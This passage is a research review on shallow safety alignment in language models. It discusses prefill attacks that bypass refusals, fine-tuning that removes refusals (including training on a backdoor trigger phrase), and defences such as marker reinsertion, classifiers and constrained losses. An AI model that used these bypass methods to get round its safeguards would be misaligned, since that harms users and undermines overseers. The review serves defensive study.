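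The harmful text in Qi and colleagues' training data stopped at 100 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) went further, supplying up to 2,500 tokens of harmful answers to open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. It also tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A model counted as refusing if a typical refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. A model that rambled or refused later would count as not refusing, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give the exact rate of harmful answers.

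In models without extra protection, supplying the first 25 tokens of the answer was enough to cut refusals on one test set from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell somewhat more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens.

Recovery training made models refuse more often, but the effect weakened as more of the answer was supplied. After 500 supplied tokens, models with this training refused about 40% of the time. Gemma-2-9B-IT with recovery training refused about 90% of the time after 100 tokens and between 47% and 61% after 500, depending on the test set. The same model almost never refused after 500 tokens without the training.

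The model learned something between a separate refusal for each position and a general rule to stop whenever the text is harmful. With separate weights for each position, protection would have ended where the training data ended, and with a general rule, 500 tokens should have made little difference. It is also unclear why protection faded, because the position and the amount of harmful text increased together. A longer harmful passage is stronger evidence that the answer is one that complies, so it may outweigh the learned tendency to refuse regardless of position. Researchers could separate the two effects by supplying a long harmless passage followed by a short harmful one.

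### Bringing back the refusal without training

The selection account's boldest prediction is about models whose weights stay fixed. Chat models read a short marker before each of their turns that shows where their answer begins. In safety training, refusals come directly after this marker. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer and let the model write up to 20 tokens separately from the answer. If those tokens contained a refusal, the system ended the answer with it; otherwise, it discarded them and continued the original answer.

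In a second version, the model writes nothing extra. Instead, a linear classifier determines whether to stop, using a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the inserted marker. For comparison, the researchers tried an older defence that prompts the model to say whether its previous text was harmful.

| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
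|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Model asked about its own text | 95–99% | 20.6% |
| Marker inserted, model continues | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Marker inserted, classifier decides | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

XSTest consists of harmless requests that contain alarming words. The last three figures in its column count only the cases in which the defence was triggered. They exclude Gemma's own refusals of harmless requests, so 0.4% is not an improvement on 14.0%. On seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, the classifier wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of answers.

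The results fit the selection account's prediction well. A model that almost never turned back on its own did so in most cases when given the right cue, with no change to its weights. Claude Sonnet 4 likewise refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

I think this result is also consistent with the first-token account. On that account, the marker recreates the situation in which the model learned to refuse, so the 20 tokens that follow it are again first tokens. Safety training attaches refusal to a cue that normally occurs once, at the start, so when the cue is moved, the refusal moves with it.

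The marker can only trigger behaviour that training has linked to it. In a DeepSeek reasoning model with weaker safety training, inserting the marker produced fewer refusals, although the classifier still worked almost perfectly.

### Where the information about harm sits

That contrast suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate abilities. Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, and took hidden states every 25 tokens. At the inserted marker, the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy on new examples, across model families. At the last token the model had written, they were consistently less accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the answer grew longer, the two kinds of conversation became easier to tell apart at the marker and harder at the last written token.

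Zhang and colleagues' classifier shows that information about harm is available at the marker, but, like the linear formula that Gröger and colleagues fitted, it doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that aligned models have an innate sense of harm, which the marker unlocks, goes further than their data support. The marker's hidden state can draw on all the earlier text, including the harmful passage, so the model may detect the harm only when the marker appears.

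It is also unclear which stage of training supplies the information. A base model has been trained on a lot of text about crime and danger, and its hidden states might separate the two kinds of text just as well. In that case, the model would learn to recognise harm during pretraining, and safety training would only connect that recognition to refusal. Running the same classifier on base models would test this.

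### Amplifying what safety training left behind

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) examine whether the small differences between aligned and base models at later tokens are related to safety. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, published in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference, they argue that safety training starts to change later positions but does not finish. Their evidence is a set of tokens that the base model still rates as more probable than the aligned model does. Most of these are punctuation, formatting and common words.

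In one experiment, researchers kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed and lowered the scores of these tokens at every step, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerates part of the change from safety training. When the first four tokens of the answer were supplied, the intervention reduced the rate of harmful answers from 47.5% to 0.2%.

Young predicted that late differences from the base model would be unrelated to harm. The experiment counts against this prediction, because answers scored as safer when those differences were exaggerated. But the evidence is limited. Generation began at the fifth token, where safety training still has a fairly strong effect. The method also pushed the model very far from its base, with a KL divergence of 6 to 10, compared with the aligned model's normal 0.5 to 1.8. An incoherent answer would also count as harmless. Scores on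 eight of nine general tests moved by at most 1.2 points, so the model could still handle ordinary questions, but this is little evidence about its replies to harmful ones.

Bach and colleagues then applied the same idea during training. They penalised the 100 tokens whose scores in the base model most exceeded their scores in the aligned model, and trained the model to imitate a teacher whose scores exaggerated the difference between the two.

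| Model | Harmful-answer rate with a supplied start | After their training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the simpler recovery examples of Qi and colleagues did almost as well, with a rate of 0.8%. The newer models started from much higher rates and kept more of the weakness, so success on Llama-2 is a poor guide to how easy other models are to repair. The 23.0% for Llama-2 is far below the 57.0% that Qi and colleagues measured, but the two teams used different requests and supplied text, so their rates are comparable only within each study.

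Before the training, Qwen-3-8B again sometimes recognised danger without refusing. It gave harmful answers to 369 of 384 requests, and in 136 of these it reasoned explicitly about safety, usually after writing the harmful content. After the training, 63 answers were harmful, and the number of safe answers with such reasoning rose from 9 to 196. The model could evidently already discuss the danger, and the training made that discussion more likely to change its behaviour.

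*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to strengthen this connection directly. The researchers trained models on recovery examples while randomly suppressing the internal refusal signal at various layers and tokens, so that the model had to learn to rebuild it. They report that this lowered attack success rates by about 95% across four model families. Their harmful starts were only 20 to 25 tokens long, a much narrower range than Qi and colleagues used. A test at 500 tokens would show whether learning to rebuild the signal carries over to longer harmful starts better than practising recovery at many positions does.

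### Newer models and what providers allow

Open models were still vulnerable to prefill attacks in 2026. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested 50 recent models and configurations in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026). In most of the large ones, nearly every harmful request succeeded in at least one of 115 attempts, compared with 75% of requests in the most resistant.

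The provider of a closed model decides what users may send. Anthropic used to promote prefilling in its developer documentation, where *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for enforcing an output format, skipping preambles and keeping a character consistent in role play.

Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, says in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, whether customers reach them through Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warned in October that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5, because a prefilled answer can now return an error. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, a request also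 fails if the customer changes an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model produced after it.

These restrictions protect the model from outside, so they are not evidence that its refusals have become deeper. Anthropic still tests for the weakness. Its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports improvements over Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but a minor regression in susceptibility to prefilling, although ordinary users cannot prefill either model. Anyone who runs an open model controls the start of every answer, so the protection has to come from the weights, which that person can also retrain.

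## Further fine-tuning: does protecting the first tokens protect the behaviour?

If refusals depend on the first few tokens of an answer, further fine-tuning should undo them mainly by changing the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. Keeping those probabilities fixed should then preserve the refusals, whatever else the model learns. Qi and colleagues tested both predictions in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the second also on Gemma-7B-1.1-IT.

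### What a few gradient steps change

Each step in the six-step experiment used up to 64 of the 100 harmful examples, so six steps made about three passes through the data. The harmful-answer rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The loss, its gradient and the KL divergence from the original model were all much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

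Harmless data produced a similar pattern for a different reason. Llama-2-7B-Chat often opens ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" In SQL Create Context, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, the answers start with the query itself. The model assigns most of the probability to its usual opening, so the first tokens of these answers produce large gradients. Ten steps on this dataset raised the harmful-answer rate to 13.6%, and ten steps on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, raised it to 22.1%. Full runs of more than 600 steps ended at 14.9% and 25.5%, so most of the increase came in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large early updates disrupt the openings of refusals as well as those of ordinary answers.

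Two later papers support this suspicion on other data. *DataShield* (2026) compares fine-tuning on the 1,000 harmless examples it rates riskiest for safety with fine-tuning on the 1,000 it rates safest. The risky examples changed the model's predictions on harmful requests most at the first tokens, while the safe ones hardly changed them at any token. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues sorted 15,000 harmless examples by the size of their gradients and trained models on 3,000 at a time. Training on the examples with the largest gradients raised the harmful-answer rate of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on those with middling gradients raised it to 5.8%. The high-gradient examples tended to have short answers, which clash with the model's wordy style and, when only a few words long, consist entirely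 of opening tokens.

A third result, from *SafeCOMM* (2025), is weaker evidence. Three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data differed from their unaligned base models over the first few tokens of answers to unsafe prompts, then quickly converged with them. But Llama-2-7B-Chat shows this pattern before any further fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the pattern alone what effect the telecommunications data had.

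### A loss that holds the opening still

The measurements locate the largest change but do not prove that it causes the loss of refusals, because the same steps also changed later tokens. To test the cause, Qi and colleagues changed the training objective so that it limits how far each position can move. Let Rₜ be the probability that the model in training gives to token t of the example answer, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gives to it. The loss at that position is

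−(2/βₜ) ln σ(βₜ ln Rₜ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and βₜ is a constant that sets the strength of the limit. The same loss can be written as

(2/βₜ) ln(1 + Rₜ^(−βₜ))

When βₜ is close to zero, the loss is approximately a constant minus ln Rₜ. The aligned model's probabilities are fixed, so minimising this loss is the same as ordinary SFT. When βₜ is large, the loss is almost zero whenever Rₜ is above 1, and about 2 ln(1/Rₜ) when it is below 1. Training then penalises making a token less probable than it was under the aligned model, but barely rewards making it more probable.

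The gradient shows how the limit works during training. It equals the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + Rₜ^βₜ)

| Probability of the training token compared with the aligned model | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times as high | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 times as high | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100 times as high | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

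Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. With these settings, once a token has become ten times as probable, training pushes it about half as hard as usual at the first position, hardly at all at the next four, and almost as hard as usual after that.

The weight never falls below zero, so the objective can slow a token's drift but not reverse it. The weight also starts at exactly 1, so the first gradient step is an ordinary SFT step. Since a few ordinary steps are enough to break the refusals, the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a technique called warm-up.

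### Results on Llama-2 and Gemma

The researchers tried three harmful datasets and three harmless ones. One harmful dataset contained harmful requests with answers, another trained the model to see itself as completely obedient, and the third trained it to comply only when a request contained a trigger phrase.

| Harmful-answer rate after fine-tuning on | Llama-2, standard | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, standard | Gemma, constrained |
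|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Trigger phrase (tested with it) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The constrained models still learned most of the harmless tasks. For summaries and database queries, the score below is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. For GSM8K it is accuracy.

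| Task score | Llama-2: before | Standard | Constrained | Gemma: before | Standard | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| SQL Create Context | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

The constraint clearly reduced task performance only for Llama-2 on GSM8K, where it removed about a quarter of the improvement from fine-tuning. It also did little for safety there, because ordinary training on GSM8K had raised the harmful-answer rate to only 3.3%.

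#### Is it really the first five tokens?

The best evidence that the first tokens matter comes from varying β on Llama-2. With β at 0.1 everywhere, training on harmful examples still raised the harmful-answer rate to 86.2%. Raising β to tighten the limit at only the first five positions lowered the rate to 4.6%. With β at 2 everywhere, the rate was 0.5%, but the model could no longer learn, and its GSM8K accuracy after training was 2.1%.

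Another setting tests whether constraining the later tokens could also protect the behaviour. Setting β to 0.5 for every token leaves the constraint on the first token unchanged, loosens it on the next four and tightens it on the rest. The model then became less safe on all three harmful datasets, at 7.2%, 17.1% and 24.3%. A stricter control would constrain only the later tokens and leave the first five free.

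On harmless data, the benefit comes more from warm-up than from the constraint. On Samsum, warm-up with the ordinary loss gave a harmful-answer rate of 3.8%, while the constraint without warm-up gave 23.1%. On harmful examples, warm-up alone did not reduce the rate (89.4%), the constraint alone reduced it to 29.1%, and the two together reduced it to 4.6%.

Bach and colleagues found that clipping large gradients to a maximum size was not enough to protect models trained on harmless data. They conclude that the choice of examples matters, not just the size of the gradient. A simpler possible explanation is the optimizer. They trained with a version of Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so clipping may barely shorten them, whereas warm-up shortens them directly.

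These tests measure whether the model refuses when it writes the whole answer itself. The constraint barely restricts tokens after the fifth, so a model trained on harmful examples could get better at continuing harmful answers while still refusing to start them. Prefilling the constrained model's response with the start of a harmful answer would show whether its safety has become even shallower.

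### Deeper alignment does not prevent the loss

Recovery training, which teaches a model to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, is a different kind of protection. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same datasets and report the results in an appendix.

| Harmful-answer rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on | Original model | Recovery-trained model | Recovery-trained, with constraint and warm-up |
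|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 5.2% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% | 3.0% |
| Trigger phrase (tested with it) | 90.9% | 80.0% | 12.7% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

Recovery training almost eliminated the accidental damage from training on harmless data. But a model that had resisted more than 95% of the time when supplied with 40 harmful tokens still answered over half of the harmful requests after training on 100 bad examples. Adding recovery training to the constraint did not consistently improve on the constraint alone.

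The contents of the datasets suggest why. Training on summaries and database queries may make the model less likely to open with a refusal, but it does not teach the model to continue a harmful answer, so the model may still be able to stop and refuse after a harmful opening. Harmful examples train the model to follow harmful text with more of it at every position, whereas recovery examples train it to switch to a refusal. A recovery-trained model should therefore assign low probability to the later tokens of harmful examples too, which should produce larger gradients there. Measuring its gradients at each position would test this explanation.

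The two experiments show that fine-tuning removes the original model's refusals by changing the first tokens of its responses, and that keeping those tokens from changing preserves the refusals. Training the model to refuse at later positions too gives fine-tuning more to undo, but fine-tuning can still undo much of that added training.

### Newer models and harder data

Several teams have since tested the constraint on newer models as a baseline for their own methods. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) used five models of 3 to 8 billion weights. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-2 and two newer models, and included training answers where the harmful text did not come at the start. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mixed 500 harmful examples into 4,500 harmless ones.

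| Source | Training data | Harmful-answer rate, standard | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Harmful examples, five models | 96.3–97.3% | 4.3–14.0% |
| Goel and colleagues | Trigger phrase, four models | 90.3–94.7% | 21.0–46.0% |
| An and colleagues | Harmful examples, three models | 87.8–95.1% | 10.1–25.2% |
| An and colleagues | BeaverTails, another harmful dataset | 62.5–64.5% | 37.8–47.7% |
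| An and colleagues | Harmful text later in the answer | 37.7–91.5% | 20.3–82.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | GSM8K with 10% harmful examples, four models | 77.0–94.5% | 34.5–80.0% |

The trigger-phrase row leaves out Phi-3.5-mini, which never learned to respond to the trigger.

The original finding still holds for plain harmful examples, though less strongly. An and colleagues got 25.2% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where Qi and colleagues had got 4.6%. Qi and colleagues got 29.1% without warm-up, close to An and colleagues' result, so a difference in the training recipe could explain the gap. All three teams also had an interest in their own methods doing better, and may have spent less effort tuning the baseline.

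Refusals also disappear at different speeds. In *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026), a Llama-3 model was still safe after five passes through 100 harmful examples, so the researchers extended training to 30 passes to find its limits.

#### When the harmful text comes later

The constraint did worst when the harmful text came later in the training answer. With Samsum as the harmless part, it lowered Llama-2's harmful-answer rate only from 77.2% to 74.7%.

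This contradicts the most literal version of the first-token account, in which constraining the first five tokens should be enough whatever follows them. It fits a version in which the tokens that need protecting are the ones that determine whether the model complies or refuses. In these answers, the first five tokens belong to a harmless task and have no bearing on safety. The tokens that determine compliance come later, where the constraint barely limits what training can change. That change can then carry over to other requests because the same weights compute every position.

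An and colleagues' method looks for that point. It compares the aligned model with a copy whose safety training they had removed, and nearly stops learning on tokens that are much more probable under the unsafe copy. In ordinary harmful answers, these tokens were concentrated near the start, as the first-token account predicts. The method reduced the harmful-answer rate for plain harmful examples to 1.8–3.9%, but when the harmful text came later, the rate ranged from 1.3% to 75.4%. The method also depends on the unsafe copy having seen similar kinds of harm. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking for Safety*, likewise argue for applying the constraint wherever a violation is likely, and report that this works better than protecting only the initial tokens.

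#### When training lasts longer

Wang and colleagues used harmful examples with the harm at the start, as is usual, and the constraint still failed on some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with the constraint. Training with the constraint also did not improve its mathematics score on GSM8K, which was 56.0%, compared with 56.6% before training and 81.7% after standard fine-tuning.

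Training length may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues' settings imply about 7,500 gradient steps, compared with about 50 in Qi and colleagues' runs on harmful examples. Suppose that, without the constraint, every step would raise a token's log probability by the same amount. Once R^β is large, it grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 150 times as many steps multiply R by 150^(1/β). This factor is about 12 at β = 2, but 22,500 at β = 0.5, the value for the first token. Real training is less regular, but a limit that only slows the drift should weaken over long runs.

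The failure in mathematics has a more familiar cause. The early tokens of harmless answers often carry information the task needs, so a model learns the task less well when training ignores them. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports this result from an experiment that ignored the first five tokens of every answer. The model's predictions for some later tokens, such as the seventh, also drifted towards those of an unsafe model.

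Wang and colleagues instead constrain particular tokens at every position. They picked the 50 tokens whose probabilities in answers to harmful requests differed most between the aligned and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B, including "I", "cannot" and "but". On the GSM8K mixture, their method reduced Qwen's HarmBench rate to 29.5% and kept its accuracy at 80.9%.

Changing the predictions the model had to match helped more than choosing which tokens to protect. In a test on news classification with the same share of harmful data, holding the whole vocabulary close to the aligned model gave a HarmBench rate of 73.0%, and holding only the 50 tokens close gave 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most distinctive of those tokens reduced the rate to 51.5%. It fell to 10.5% when the target became a mix of the aligned model's usual predictions and those it makes when given only the answer so far, without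 the request.

Shallow alignment would explain why the constraint's target matters. Matching a reference model's predictions can only preserve refusals that the reference model would still give at that point in the answer. Partway through a harmful answer, the aligned model is likely to continue, so matching its predictions there preserves very little safety.

### Who can hold the tokens still

Qi and colleagues suggest the constraint for services such as OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, where customers supply the data but the provider runs the training, chooses the loss and can compute the original model's probabilities. They warn that attackers may adapt, and An and colleagues' results support this.

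A developer that releases a model's weights can't control the fine-tuning loss, because anyone who downloads them can train with the ordinary one. The effects of recovery training are part of the released weights, but Llama-2-7B-Chat with this training still answered more than half of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

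## Further fine-tuning: curvature, data volume and missing knowledge

The constrained objective protects refusals by limiting how the model's output probabilities can move. The other explanations concern the weights and the pretraining data, and they make different predictions about how long a trained behaviour lasts. If refusals depend on a few directions in the weights, training on unrelated tasks should not affect those directions. If safety training had a much weaker effect on the model than pretraining did, further training should pull the model back towards its base version. If fine-tuning only brings out what a model has already learned, a small update should not bring out anything the model never learned.

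### A target that training should miss

Suppose refusals depend on d = 100 directions in a model with n = 7 billion weights. A random update spreads its squared length evenly over all directions on average, so the share that falls on those 100 is

d/n = 100 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000014

or about one part in 70 million. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove this and show that a much larger overlap is very unlikely. On this reasoning, harmless fine-tuning should leave refusals alone. Yet ten steps on dialogue summaries were enough to weaken those of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

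Much of the support for a small safety region comes from a pruning experiment in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). According to Springer and colleagues, safety collapsed when a particular 3% of the weights were altered, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect. But 3% of seven billion weights is 210 million, and a random update would put 3% of its squared length on that many weights. That is about two million times the share that falls on the 100 directions in the example. Pruning also sets weights to zero, whereas the fine-tuning updates measured so far changed the weights by less than 1% overall. The experiment shows that refusals depend on some weights more than on others, but it gives no reason to think that they depend on only 100 directions.

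### How curvature could bend training towards the target

Springer's team keep the idea of a small sensitive region but drop the assumption that updates are random. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information, a matrix that records how strongly the model's predictions on a set of safety examples respond to small movements of the weights. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in the space of weights, and the matching eigenvalue λᵢ gives the sensitivity along it. If an update moves the weights by aᵢ along direction i, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about

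½ (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …)

The theory treats this divergence as the loss of safety. That assumes the aligned model already gives every answer in the safety examples its ideal probability.

The theory applies when three conditions hold: a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero, the new task's first gradient has almost no component along the sensitive directions, and the curvature of the new task's loss turns the gradient towards those directions during training.

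A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this works. Both start at zero, and the safety loss is ½y², so it is sensitive only to y. The loss on the new task is −x − 2xy. At the start, only a change in x lowers the new task's loss, so training changes only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers that loss, and the gradient on y grows with x. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t².

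| Training time t | x | y | Safety loss ½y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.0128 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the safety loss by 2⁴ = 16. In the general case, the predicted loss is at least about γ²t⁴/8, where t is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate) and γ measures how strongly the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. This law covers only early training on tasks that look unrelated to safety. When the first gradient already points along the sensitive directions, as one would expect with harmful examples, movement along them grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t².

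Springer and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is inevitable under these conditions, and that a defence which identifies the sensitive directions once and keeps updates away from them will fail as those directions change.

#### A gap in the proof

The three conditions do not guarantee the t⁴ law, because curvature can, but need not, carry training away from the safe weights. If the safety loss in the example is changed to ½(y − x²)², y is still the only sensitive direction at the start, and all three conditions still hold. Training follows the same path, with y very close to x², but the set of safe weights now curves along with it. The safety loss is therefore only about ½t⁸, which at t = 0.2 is about 600 times smaller than in the table. The proof misses such cases because its last step drops an error term that can be as large as t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small.

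In Qi and colleagues' earlier runs, which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten of more than 600 steps was enough on its own to prevent most of the rise in the harmful-answer rate. This result is also hard to reconcile with curvature as the main cause. The theory treats training as a smooth path, along which a lower learning rate only slows the movement, so this warm-up should shorten the path by a percent or two and reduce a loss proportional to t⁴ by less than a tenth. The first large steps seem to do damage that a smooth path would avoid. The comparison is rough, because a harmful-answer rate is not a KL divergence and a full run goes beyond early training.

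#### What the experiments tested

To check the first condition, the researchers estimated the Fisher information of each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues dominated. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so if each answer supplied one gradient, nearly all of the 4,096 eigenvalues had to be zero regardless of the model.

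The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. A judge model scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the scores for five of the datasets.

| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
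| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 harmless instructions, chosen for gradients like those of harmful data | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Two of the LoRA runs on Llama did not make the model more harmful, although the paper states that all fine-tuning did. On the harmful examples, LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning in both models, so restricting an update to low rank does not by itself protect a model.

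To connect these scores with the theory, Springer and colleagues put each finished update into the formula for the safety loss and called the result its overlap score. With full fine-tuning, the more damaging datasets mostly had higher overlap scores, but the gradient-selected instructions had an overlap score much like that of harmless data even though they raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the overlap score did not track harmfulness. They suspect that the intruder dimensions LoRA adds make the original Fisher information a poor guide.

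They present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but it can only be calculated after training, because it requires the finished update. A larger update in the same direction also gets a higher score. None of these experiments measured whether the first gradient avoids the sensitive directions, whether it later turns towards them, or whether the loss grows as t⁴.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

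Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that safety occupies a separate region. For five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the strongest directions of the update that turned the base model into an aligned one. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful answers and measured how much of each new update lay along those directions.

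Updates from useful and harmful training data did not favour these directions over random ones, but the part of each update that lay along them had an unusually large effect on behaviour. In one test, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of maths and 20% harmful examples, then kept only part of the update.

| Part of the update kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness, 1 to 5 |
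|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Random half of the directions | 52% | 1.68 |
| Strongest half of the alignment directions | 55% | 1.80 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

A defence that removes the alignment directions from an update would therefore reduce useful learning along with harmful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues found this trade-off in all five models.

The researchers also compared the strongest directions of different updates. Every pair overlapped more than chance would produce. The maths update overlapped more with the harmful update than the alignment update did, and in models tuned only for safety, the largest overlap was between the maths and safety updates. This is evidence against a separate safety subspace, because safety training and harmful training should share such a subspace if they change the same behaviour in opposite ways.

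This suggests a simpler reason why harmless training disturbs refusals. If many tasks use the same few influential directions, training on maths can affect refusals from the first step, and curvature isn't needed to explain the effect. The evidence is indirect because the study measured finished updates rather than first gradients. Still, it casts doubt on the curvature theory's second condition, that the first gradient avoids the sensitive directions.

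The researchers' evidence does not support extending the conclusion to hidden states. They inferred that models do not separate harmful and harmless prompts internally because the two vary along largely the same directions. But two groups can vary along the same directions and still have different averages, and a linear classifier needs only one direction in which they differ. Zhang and colleagues found such a direction with their classifiers at the inserted answer marker.

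### The pull of the pretraining data

A base model typically learns from trillions of tokens, and safety training adds a tiny fraction of that. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this imbalance makes aligned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, and calls this tendency elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor, because text that it predicts well takes fewer bits to store. A model with limited capacity does best overall by fitting the largest dataset most closely. The theory imagines a model that learns from three datasets: a large one of size D₁ for pretraining, a smaller one of size D₂ for alignment, and a very small one for further fine-tuning. As the third dataset grows, the code lengths of the other two change at rates inversely proportional to their sizes:

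(change for alignment data) / (change for pretraining data) ≈ constant × D₁/D₂

If a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 10 billion of alignment data, further fine-tuning would change its fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring, the alignment data, further.

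The proof assumes that the probabilities of texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their distributions have the same parameters. The researchers describe the choice of distribution as the main theoretical weakness.

Two other problems seem more serious. In the proof, the model learns from all three datasets together. A hundred examples mixed into trillions of tokens would change almost nothing. Actual fine-tuning uses only the new examples, which is why a hundred of them can have a large effect.

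The result also has the wrong sign for the intended conclusion. The theorem shows that a constant minus the code length rises for the alignment data. The code therefore gets shorter, so the model predicts the alignment data slightly better after the new data are added. Mixing in unrelated data evens out the predictions, which helps with texts that had low probability after pretraining. The researchers interpret the rise as forgetting, but the theorem doesn't support that, so the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

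#### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues first tested whether a model is easier to train backwards than forwards. They saved three snapshots of a model during one pass of SFT and had each snapshot write answers to new prompts. They then trained later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones (backward) and earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones (forward). The loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. For Llama-2-7B, it was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward on general instructions, and 0.273 backward and 0.281 forward on safety data. This fits a pull towards the pretrained model, but the loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, and the earlier snapshots may have written more predictable text.

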